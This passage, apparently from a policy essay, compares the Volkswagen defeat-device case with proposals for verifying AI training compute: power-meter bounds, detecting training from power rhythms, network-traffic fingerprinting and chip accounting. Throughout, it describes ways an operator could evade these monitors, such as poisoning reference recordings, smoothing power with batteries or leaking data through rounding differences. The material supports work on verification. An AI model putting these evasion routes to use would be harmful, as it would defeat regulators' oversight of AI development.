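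These methods work only on records that exist. If the operator leaves 1,000 chips off the list, every declared record can still be true, in which case p is zero and no amount of sampling will reveal the omission. If the firmware miscounted, a record of what it reported doesn't help unless the verifier can recalculate the work or compare the record with evidence from another source. In the Volkswagen case, signed statements helped to establish liability because the company's certification applications left out the software that was in the cars. But they did so only after other evidence had exposed the software, and by then Volkswagen had been selling the cars since the 2009 model year.

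Another argument for trusting Google is that it rents TPUs to other companies, which may rely on attestation to confirm that a machine is running the expected firmware. If Google misused the keys behind that attestation, it would risk losing those customers as well as angering a regulator.

This is a good reason to expect a company to protect its keys, but a weaker reason to believe its operation counts. Cloud customers usually pay for chips by the hour, so they have little reason to check a count of operations. If they paid by the operation, they would complain about a meter that read too high, whereas a regulator would worry about one that read too low. Customers also can't see the chips that the company uses for its own models. Buyers of Volkswagen's diesels also had an interest in honest certification, but the US government and California contended that those buyers had mistakenly believed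 the cars were cleaner than they were.

Customers' reliance on the meter would be more useful if the operator had to run the same meter firmware on rented and in-house chips. Customers or auditors could then test the meter on a rented chip with their own workloads, and the verifier could check that the in-house chips reported the same firmware hash. To cheat, the operator would have to make the meter give false readings on its own chips without any customer noticing the same fault. These checks would still not reveal a chip missing from the list.

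## How the diesel cheating was found

Volkswagen's diesels with the cheating software had been on American roads for more than four years when researchers from West Virginia University measured their exhaust outside a laboratory. Regulators also tested cars already in use, once they had covered at least 50,000 miles, but they ran those tests on rollers, as they did for approval, so the software could detect them too. American rules required a road test for heavy trucks but not for cars.

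### A study meant to show that diesels could be clean

The road tests grew out of a finding by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit on certain routes. The United States had stricter limits, and European manufacturers sold diesels there certified to meet them. ICCT wanted to test some of these cars to prove to European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible.

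ICCT requested proposals on 7 November 2012, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, a set of slides by the university's team (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The project received about $69,000, just over a third of what the university had proposed. The team planned to test near its Morgantown campus and in north Florida, but went to southern California to find suitable cars. CARB had a vehicle laboratory there and agreed to test two of the cars on rollers, so a regulator had laboratory results for the same cars from the start.

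The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap and two cars that used urea, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. It got two of the three cars from rental agencies and one from a private owner, and didn't need Volkswagen's permission for any of this.

### What the road tests measured

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the cars' makers. The team had fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of analysers that samples the exhaust as the car drives. It used five routes: a Los Angeles highway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. The limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

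| Route | Jetta, g/km (multiple of limit) | Passat, g/km (multiple of limit) | BMW, g/km (multiple of limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles highway | 0.61 (14) | 0.34 (8) | 0.05 (1.1) |
| Central Los Angeles | 0.99 (23) | 0.81 (19) | 0.07 (1.6) |
| Mountain road | 1.51 (35) | 0.67 (16) | 0.41 (9.5) |
| San Diego | 1.48 (34) | 0.68 (16) | Not tested |
| San Francisco | Not tested | 0.82 (19) | 0.05 (1.2) |

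On the rollers at CARB's laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre over the official cycle and the Passat 0.016, both well within the limit. The Los Angeles city route largely follows the streets on which engineers had based that cycle decades earlier. On this route, the Jetta emitted about 45 times as much NOx as on the rollers, and the Passat about 50 times as much.

Traffic in the road tests was slower than in the official laboratory cycle, and the instruments and passengers made the Volkswagens about a tenth heavier than the weight assumed in the laboratory. But the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered NOx emissions, since a cold start normally produces more.

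John German, who ran the project for ICCT, told LSA Magazine (2016) that he first suspected a faulty car, while the university's team suspected its instruments and kept recalibrating them. Tests at CARB's laboratory helped to rule out instrument error. When both sets of instruments measured the Passat on the rollers, the laboratory's gave 0.018 grams per kilometre and the portable ones 0.015. The portable instruments read slightly low, and an error of that size could not have produced a result 19 times the limit.

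A fault in the cars was also unlikely to explain the excess NOx. The team had checked all three cars with a scan tool before the tests and found no fault codes, so the cars' own diagnostics had not flagged the problem.

The BMW stayed close to the emissions limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel could do so in ordinary driving. But on the mountain road it emitted nearly ten times the limit, so a high reading on a demanding route was not in itself evidence of cheating.

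### A gap without a cause

The Passat and the BMW both used urea, yet their results were very different. Thompson and colleagues considered several engineering explanations. The Passat's catalyst might have been too small or of a different type, its controls might have worked differently, or Volkswagen might have chosen to inject less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often.

For the Jetta, the researchers suspected the burn-offs that clean the particulate filter, because these seemed to stop the car from cleaning its NOx trap. On three routes, a burn-off occurred in one of two runs, and NOx was 19% to 97% higher in that run. The burn-offs did raise emissions, though rush-hour traffic also contributed to the largest increase. But they could explain only a small part of the excess, because the Jetta still emitted roughly 10 to 32 times the limit in the runs without a burn-off.

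A longer trip made the cause less clear. The team drove the Passat almost 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged about six times the limit. Yet on flat stretches of motorway, with cruise control set at about 120 kilometres per hour, they fell below the limit. Emissions that vary with hills and traffic suggest weak emission controls, and the exhaust readings did not show that software was the cause. The team had found a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in two of the three cars it tested, and it warned against drawing general conclusions from so few.

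### The recall and California's follow-up tests

The team presented its data at a workshop on 30 March 2014 and delivered the final report to ICCT on 15 May. Over the following year, Volkswagen attributed the results to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, according to EPA's notice of violation. In December 2014 the company announced a voluntary recall to install new software.

CARB let the recall go ahead but said it would check the results. It began testing a 2012 model with the new software in May 2015. According to CARB's 18 September letter to Volkswagen, NOx on the road had fallen somewhat but was still much higher than expected. The car now also exceeded the NOx limit on some of the official cycles.

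CARB's engineers then looked for the problem in the laboratory, where they could control the conditions. They repeatedly drove the car through the second phase of the official cycle on the rollers. A properly working car's emissions should have stayed low, because its engine and catalyst were warm and each repetition put the same load on them. Instead, the car injected too little urea, and its NOx emissions rose as the test continued.

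This result narrowed down the cause much further than the road tests had. The laboratory has no hills, wind or traffic, so none of them could explain the rise. The obvious difference from the official test was the order and number of the phases, which suggested that software treated the official sequence differently. The evidence was still indirect, since a badly designed urea system might also fall behind during a long drive. Two years later, Contag and colleagues published a firmware analysis explaining how the software followed the test.

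CARB showed Volkswagen its results on 8 July 2015, and several technical meetings followed. Volkswagen needed approval to sell its 2016 models. CARB and EPA made clear they would withhold approval until the company explained the emissions and assured them that the new cars did not have the same problem. On 3 September, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the regulators that the cars had a defeat device.

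Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year, and laboratory work was essential because it eliminated them one after another. *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* quotes Richard Corey, CARB's executive officer, who credited the admission to "dogged detective work in the lab". But Volkswagen confessed only when it could not get its new models approved without a convincing explanation. *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device; VW responds* (Kotrba, 2015) reports that the admission followed the agencies' demand for an explanation. EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, about two and a half years after the first road tests.

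German found Volkswagen's conduct during the recall "completely incomprehensible". He argued that the company could have removed the defeat device with the new software and nobody would have known. But because full emission controls caused wear, doing so would probably have fixed the emissions problem at the expense of broken filters and dissatisfied customers.

### Changing the test to find suspicious software

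After Volkswagen admitted using defeat devices, EPA announced on 25 September 2015 that it would add screening for them to its routine checks. CARB sent manufacturers a similar notice.

In a letter dated 2 November, *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015), CARB told Volkswagen that the new tests had produced evidence of a defeat device in its larger 3.0-litre diesels. EPA issued a second notice of violation the same day, alleging emissions of up to nine times the standard in model years 2014 to 2016. On 19 November Volkswagen told EPA that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had the device. Regulators had needed well over a year to establish the cause in the smaller cars, but they found the second device within six weeks of announcing the new screening, helped by knowing what to look for.

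ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) turned this approach into a seven-step method that outsiders can use without access to the software. Testers compare a car's results in the approval test with its results under changed conditions. A sharp rise in emissions at a particular temperature or after a particular time may mean the software has changed the settings.

ICCT demonstrated the method on two diesel Mercedes C-Class cars. Exhaust recirculation and the effectiveness of the urea system both fell at an outside temperature of around 12 °C. Recirculation also depended on some measure of engine temperature. The urea system lost further effectiveness depending on the running time, distance driven or urea used since the engine started. The effects seemed to add up, and in the worst combination emissions were up to 20 times the limit.

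The method can show under which conditions emissions change, but it has difficulty identifying the exact trigger. In the last example, time, distance and urea consumption all increase as the car drives, so ICCT could not tell which of them the software used. It described its findings as "potential" or "suspected" defeat devices. Whether such a device is illegal depends on which legal definition applies.

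Testers can also miss a defeat device. Suppose they can vary six conditions, each with two settings, such as a warm or a cold start. Trying every combination would take 2^6 = 64 tests. Changing one condition at a time would take only seven, including the original test, but would miss software that responds only when two conditions change together. Volkswagen's later software combined a steering-wheel check with other conditions.

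### From the laboratory to the road

Europe had started work on road testing before the scandal. Thompson and colleagues mention a European Commission working group that was considering random driving cycles in the laboratory and portable instruments on the road as ways to make tests less predictable. ICCT (2014) collected data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, including the three American ones. Almost all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to that working group or had a stake in it.

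After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. According to LSA Magazine, about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit.

The EU introduced compulsory road tests for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A driver takes the car on town, country and motorway roads for 90 to 120 minutes, with portable instruments attached. Traffic and routes differ between tests, so software can't compare the trip with a stored speed pattern as Volkswagen's did.

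At first the rules were lenient. A diesel car had to emit no more than 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory, but could emit 2.1 times as much on the road. The EU later reduced this allowance, which partly reflects the uncertainty of portable instruments:

| Stage of the road-test rules | Multiple of the laboratory limit | NOx allowed for a diesel car, mg/km |
|---|---|---|
| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
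| New models from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| New models from September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The tests still exclude very cold and very hot weather, high altitudes and the most aggressive driving, so a manufacturer could weaken the emission controls in those conditions without failing a road test. However, the car has to perform well in a much wider range of conditions than in a warm laboratory.

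A second change was to test more cars after they had gone on sale. A manufacturer can prepare a car for an approval test, but has less control over one that an inspector takes from an ordinary owner. Since September 2020, each EU country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the previous year. A country with 2 million registrations would have to make 50 checks, only some of which must concern emissions. The Commission can also test vehicles itself, which partly addresses German's complaint that manufacturers could get approval from the most lenient national authority and every other EU country had to accept it.

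### A monitor in every car

Euro 7, the EU's next set of vehicle emission rules, will require cars to monitor their own exhaust. As adopted in 2024, the rules apply to new models of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027. For buses and lorries, the corresponding dates are 28 May 2028 and 28 May 2029.

*On-board monitoring* goes further than on-board diagnostics because it has to detect when the emissions themselves are too high. It uses sensors and calculations to track pollutants such as NOx during everyday driving and stores the results for inspectors. Regulators could then see a pattern across thousands of cars, more than they would have time to test individually.

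These monitors resemble a self-operated usage meter even more closely than the diagnostics do, and a dishonest manufacturer could make one read low. Inspectors can catch this by attaching portable instruments to a car, driving it and comparing the two readings. Euro 7 keeps road tests alongside the monitors, so a manufacturer would have to falsify the results of both.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

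Evidence suggests that new diesels emit much less NOx than earlier ones did. Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre tested 19 cars on the road for a study published in 2019. The diesels built to the newer standards emitted no more than 168 milligrams per kilometre in road tests that followed the rules. That is up to about twice the laboratory limit, compared with the average of more than six times the limit that governments had found in 2016. The sample was small and included petrol and gas cars, and the study can't show how the diesels will perform after years of use. Cleaner new models also don't reduce emissions from the older diesels still on the road.

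The gap has not closed for carbon dioxide, which depends on how much fuel a car burns. New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel-consumption meters since 2021, and manufacturers report the readings. In March 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much, largely because their owners charged them less often than the test assumed.

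Manufacturers built the meters that produced these unflattering figures, so an instrument made by a regulated firm can provide useful evidence against that firm's interests. But the readings did not determine whether a manufacturer met its carbon dioxide target, which still depended on the laboratory test. Manufacturers therefore had much less to gain from a low reading than an AI developer would if a chip meter decided whether its model exceeded a compute threshold.

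## What measurements outside the chip can establish

The researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesels outside the laboratory could drive rented and borrowed cars on public roads, but AI chips sit in buildings the operator controls. Anyone can rent a TPU over the internet, but a remote customer can't attach an instrument to it. Observers outside the building can do little more than find it. Ansari mentions infrared imaging, which can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. For anything more precise, a verifier would need the operator's permission or a legal right to enter.

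Instruments outside a chip also cannot measure computation directly. A car's exhaust contains the pollutant that the law limits, so an analyser can measure it directly. A verifier could measure the electricity a chip uses or the heat it gives off, but would then have to convert that reading into a number of operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development, warns that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with physical sensors.

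The advantage of sensors outside the chip over an on-chip meter is that their readings don't pass through the operator's hardware or software. A verifier could clamp a power meter around a supply cable, or put an antenna, a microphone or a thermal camera beside a rack, and seal the instrument against tampering. Power is the most promising of these signals for measuring the amount of computation, because every operation uses some energy.

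### Why equal energy can mean different amounts of work

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint of November 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham work out how much hidden computation a power meter could rule out if the operator were trying to deceive the verifier. They start from a simple model of a chip's power use:

P = r × F + P₀

Here P is the power the chip draws, F the number of operations it performs each second, r the energy each operation takes, and P₀ the overhead, the power it draws for everything except computing. The meter measures only P. The verifier could calculate F from P if it knew r and P₀, but those two values depend on what the chip is doing.

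The energy per operation depends mainly on the number format. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers involves far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit ones. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, changing the format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied also matter, because a circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, and multiplying zeros switches few bits. Changing only the values made a difference of almost a factor of two. Fetching data from more distant memory added only about 4% in these tests, though it would probably add more in work that depends heavily on memory. A chip running at a higher voltage also uses more energy for the same operation. The researchers could not control the A100's clock speed, which determines its voltage, so they took a factor of about 1.5 from the physics of such chips.

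Across the measured combinations, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One joule could therefore power anywhere from about 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. Without knowing which combination a chip was running, an observer can infer only a wide range of possible operation counts from its energy use.

### The largest hidden computation a power reading allows

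The researchers express the remaining uncertainty as a number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the power reading, divided by the amount the machine could have done in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the operator could have hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity without drawing a suspicious amount of power. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work.

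The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the verifier: that the meter is perfectly accurate and nobody can forge its readings, and that the declared work took place in its declared format. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so the verifier would need another way to check it.

Two things then limit the hidden work. The total energy has to be no higher than honest work could explain, and the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. For declared work in a 16-bit format on an A100, the published measurements give approximately:

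β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The first expression is the energy limit. The declared work might take anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, and a hidden operation as little as 0.51. Dividing the uncertainty of 1.09 by 0.51 gives 2.14. The 0.26 comes from the 41.2-watt uncertainty in the overhead. The second expression is the time limit. If the declared work uses 40% of the capacity, 60% of the time is free, and the A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

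More declared work lets an operator hide more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The two limits meet when declared work uses about 42% of capacity, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, therefore, a verifier with only the power reading and the checked number format could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire capacity in the declared format.

The figure of 1.16 is a ceiling because it puts every uncertain quantity at its most unfavourable value at once, which perhaps no real workload could do. The researchers therefore tried hiding computation on a real A100. They hid 0.41 of its capacity while keeping its energy use within the range that an honest run could explain. The true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even at 0.41, too much computation can be hidden for a power meter alone to be a useful measure.

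The measurements behind these results were fairly thorough for a single type of chip. The researchers ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. They measured idle power in five states and found a range of 62.9 to 96.2 watts, which they then widened to allow for meter error. To find how much energy hidden operations use, they added increasing amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second period and recorded the rise in energy. When they repeated the key measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%.

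### What narrows the bound

A verifier could reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. The table applies the results to the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 30 days, which could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed. The converted figures are only illustrative, because the example uses faster chips than the A100 and nobody has measured β for a whole cluster.

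| What the verifier has, in addition to everything above it | β | Operations not excluded in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power reading and checked number format | At most 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| The same, as demonstrated on a real chip | At least 0.41 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | 0.88 × 10^25 |
| Assumption that hidden work costs as much energy as a typical AI workload | 0.071 | 0.18 × 10^25 |
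| Assumption that the chip was never cold and empty | 0.059 | 0.15 × 10^25 |

The example is close to the worst case because its declared work uses 40% of the chips' capacity. The verifier could not rule out a hidden run almost three times the EU threshold using the power reading and number format alone. Using everything in the table, it could rule out a hidden run of threshold size within those 30 days. But the remaining 0.15 × 10^25 is about four times the margin by which the declared run exceeds the threshold, so even the best power measurement could not establish whether a run close to the threshold was above or below it.

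The remaining uncertainty also grows with time. Over a year at full speed, the same 10,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. The smallest uncertainty in the table, 5.9%, would then be 1.9 × 10^25 operations. An operator could hide almost two threshold-sized runs within that margin if it could spread each thinly over the year.

Rerunning the declared work makes a large difference because it replaces a wide range of possible values for energy per operation with a measured one. The measurement applies only if the verifier's chip behaves like the operator's. The β of 0.34 assumes that the two chips differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation, slightly more than the researchers found between A100s. If they differed by 0.2, as chips from different makers might, β would be about 0.54. A regulator could buy Nvidia chips, but it would have to get TPUs from the company it was checking,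 at least until they go on general sale.

The verifier must also know the operator's clock speed. Without it, β stays at about 1, and rerunning the work achieves almost nothing. The chip could report its own clock speed, but the verifier would then be relying on the operator's hardware again. The data centre could fix the speed by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chip's radio emissions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider none of these methods ready for use.

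The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the adversary, not on extra evidence. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the tests did useless work, multiplying zeros. The researchers therefore measured a layer of a real language model processing real text and found that its operations took about five times as much energy. They don't claim that all useful work takes at least that much. A weaker assumption is that anyone secretly training a leading model would use a 16-bit format. That lowers the initial 1.16 to 0.66, or 1.7 × 10^25 operations in the example.

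The researchers read the A100's own energy counter. In a real installation, a meter on a supply cable would also pick up losses in the power equipment and perhaps cooling, which would make the overhead less certain and β larger. A data centre operator could also choose how to distribute declared work among thousands of chips, and no formula yet exists for how that would affect the total.

Road tests could expose the Volkswagens because their excess emissions were far larger than any measurement error. When computation is estimated from a chip's power use, however, the uncertainty can be as large as the training run's entire computation. Even a perfect conversion from power to computation would include recomputation, which developers may leave out of their own totals.

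### Power as evidence of the kind of work

Power readings can also help identify what kind of work is running, and the evidence for this is more encouraging. Chips that train a model together repeat a cycle about once a second. They calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Chips that answer users' questions have no steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

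*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes looking for this rhythm with a meter on a building's power supply. The rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the paper adapts a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone whose pitch drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would lose most of the signal.

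The researchers also simulated eight ways for an operator to hide the rhythm. The most effective one concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, that method also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day if the verifier checked every five minutes, so the researchers used a stricter standard of one false alarm per thousand runs for the full-day test. All these results come from simulated data centres. Other equipment with a similar cycle could set off the detector, and an operator with enough battery storage could smooth out its power use entirely. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The simulations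 begin to provide such rates, but a regulator would need figures from a working data centre.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe on the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 to record 23.4 hours of electric current. Kimpson first recorded the current during the operator's declared work, which was running a small language model and sitting idle, and then looked for anything that differed from those recordings. This method needed no examples of hidden training to learn from, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five different ways.

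The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. A data centre that served many models would also have to record a much longer list of declared work. An alarm would mean only that the chip was doing something undeclared, and scientific calculations unrelated to AI set the detector off almost continuously.

The method's main weakness is familiar from emissions testing. The verifier has to make its reference recordings on the operator's own chips, and the operator knows when it is doing so. If the recordings leave out some of the declared work, the verifier will notice frequent false alarms. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recordings, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it with no sign of failure. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread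 them over several days, and occasionally run known examples of training to check that the alarm still works.

Neither method counts operations, so neither could show whether a declared training run had exceeded 10^25 FLOP. They would be more useful for checking a claim that a building runs finished models and does no training. A developer that described most of a large training run as inference would then have to disguise its power use as well as falsify its records.

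### Recording traffic and repeating the work

A verifier could also record what goes in and out of a data centre and later check whether the declared work explains it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every network connection between the data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would keep the traffic itself.

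Suppose a language model answers a customer's question. The device hashes the data that carries the answer, and the operator stores the question, the answer and the details needed to repeat the calculation. Months later, the verifier picks that hash at random. The operator sends the stored data to a secure facility, which runs the declared model on the same question and hashes the result. If the new hash matches the old one, the stored record is genuine and the declared model can account for the answer. If the operator used a different model, the hashes should differ.

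The operator can't choose which answers the verifier will check and can't alter the records afterwards. The evidence comes from ordinary operation, so this is more like a road test than a test on rollers. Equipment outside the chips produces the hashes, so the verifier also doesn't have to rely on the chip designer's signature.

The operator would also have reason to distrust such a device, which might leak customers' data or trade secrets to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre and give each side a copy of the signal. The operator can then check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the operator has not altered them, without either having to trust a processor the other supplied.

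The operator would still have to let inspectors monitor the site for other ways of sending data out, such as an undeclared cable or a radio transmitter. It would also have to store all the traffic, which for 100,000 chips could reach 1,260 petabytes a year under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The two sides would need a secure facility for repeating the work, with either the same kind of chip or software that reproduces the chip's behaviour exactly. For TPUs, Google would have to supply the chips or the details needed to imitate them. The verifier wouldn't have to trust those chips completely if it also controlled their network connections.

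An exact match is difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. If the facility tolerates small differences, an operator could use them to smuggle out information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every chip is busy answering users and that the operator controls every answer. Recent software can make the results repeat exactly under fixed conditions, which would prevent most of this leakage, but the operator would have to keep detailed records of how it ran each calculation.

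The design is still a proposal. Its developers have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Engineers have already built the main components for uses such as monitoring financial trades, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

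Even a working device would reveal little about a training run whose results stayed inside the data centre, because it checks only what crosses the boundary. A developer could train a model for months without sending it out. The proposal is designed mainly to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out. To detect the work itself, the verifier would have to monitor the internal network between the chips, which the researchers intend to cover in later research, or check how much capacity the declared work left unused.

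### Comparing verified work with total capacity

*Compute accounting* is a way to do the latter. The verifier works out how much work a fleet of chips could have done, confirms how much of the declared work took place, and checks whether the remaining capacity is large enough for a hidden training run. The method resembles a financial audit and requires no meter on the chip.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier might check an operator's chip use. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The operator keeps a register of what each chip does. The verifier repeats a sample of that work in a secure facility, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a hidden training run.

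At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 operations on the chips in the example takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days, so the verifier would have to account for more than 90% of those chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of that size, or more than 99.2% over a year. The required precision increases with the size of the fleet and the length of the period, which is a serious problem for a company with as many chips as Google.

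Counting hours is also not enough, because a chip can be busy without being fully used. In the 10,000-chip example, every chip works on the declared run for all 30 days, so every chip-hour is accounted for. But the run uses only 40% of the chips' peak capacity, which leaves about 1.6 × 10^25 operations unaccounted for. Much of that capacity is unusable because chips spend time waiting for data. If the verifier assumed that no workload could exceed 50% of peak speed, only about 0.26 × 10^25 operations would be unaccounted for.

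The result therefore depends heavily on how efficiently a developer could have used its chips. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to assume that the declared work ran efficiently. This gives the operator a reason to avoid waste, but an honest developer with slow code would appear to have spare capacity for hidden work. Another option is to compare the chips' physical signals with those of the declared work, as Kimpson did with electric current. The methods complement each other because accounting shows how much hidden work was possible, and a current probe could show whether a chip was doing anything else at the time.

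Parts of this method are available now. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as the operator or a law let them in, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The secure facility is much harder, because it would have to run the operator's most valuable code without leaking it and in a way the verifier trusted. They call this "a tall order", though they were thinking mainly of rival states. A domestic regulator that already has a legal right to inspect a company's code might find it easier, but it would still need chips to run that code on.

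Inspectors would also have to check smaller data centres, because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. A group of buildings with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run.

A verifier could reduce the accounting needed by making some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips that serve users into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the operator's code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. However, the operator could no longer switch those chips to training when fewer users were online.

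## Penalties, disclosure and divided roles

Cheating on a regulation pays when the gain is greater than the expected penalty:

G > p × K

A purely calculating firm would cheat when G > pK, where G is its gain from cheating, p is the chance of being caught, and K is the resulting loss from fines, compensation, legal costs and damage to its reputation. If cheating would bring in €100 million and discovery would cost €2 billion, the firm would cheat if it thought the chance of discovery was below 5%. A regulator can deter it by raising the penalty or making discovery more likely.

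### What the cheating cost Volkswagen

Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million diesel cars worldwide, according to iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*. The company says the scandal has cost it about €33 billion (reported in *VW-Aktie im Minus*, October 2026). Although only about 5% of the cars were in the United States, penalties and compensation there accounted for more than $20 billion of the total (about €18.2 billion, as converted in dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, 2026).

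| | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the software | 590,000 | About 10.4 million |
| Cost to Volkswagen | About €18 billion | About €15 billion |
| Cost per car | About €31,000 | About €1,400 |

The right-hand column is what remains after subtracting the American figures, and the exchange rate is from 2026, not the years when Volkswagen paid. Neither choice could account for a more than twentyfold difference.

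Nobody has published what Volkswagen gained per car. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* that a urea system cost European carmakers €687 per vehicle. If Volkswagen had saved that much per car, cheating would have been profitable in the United States only if the chance of discovery was below about 2%, but in the rest of the world it would have been profitable at a chance of up to almost 50%. The real gain was probably larger, because Volkswagen's supervisors doubted that the company could sell enough cars that met the American limit. At a gain of €3,000 per car, cheating outside the United States would have been profitable even if discovery had been certain.

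Volkswagen learned of these costs only afterwards, and its managers may have expected much smaller ones. But the calculation suggests that the fraud was ruinous because of American enforcement.

Penalties made up about a fifth of the $20 billion American total. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims that included customs fraud. Much of the rest went on buying back or repairing cars, compensating owners and paying for environmental programmes. EPA lists two 2016 settlements that dealt with the cars themselves, one for each engine size.

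### Who paid

German prosecutors date the alleged offences from November 2006 to September 2015, when the scandal broke. Over almost nine years, the managers who benefit from a decision may leave before anyone is penalised for it. In one of the current trials, prosecutors accuse five people of seeking high profits for Volkswagen to increase their own salaries and bonuses (cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*).

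A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025. The former head of diesel development received the longest sentence, four and a half years in prison, and the former head of drive electronics received two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. One was 15 months, and the other was 22 months according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025) but 10 months according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). The judges treated the case as especially serious fraud and put the damage at about €2.1 billion, according to inSüdthüringen's *VW-Abgasskandal*.

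Those verdicts were still under appeal in late November 2026. The conviction of Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, became final in December 2025. He received a 21-month suspended sentence and had to pay €1.1 million. American courts sent former employees to prison much sooner, and some have already served their terms.

The last large trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. The six defendants are presumed innocent. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, denies any criminal responsibility, and a court has suspended his trial because of his health.

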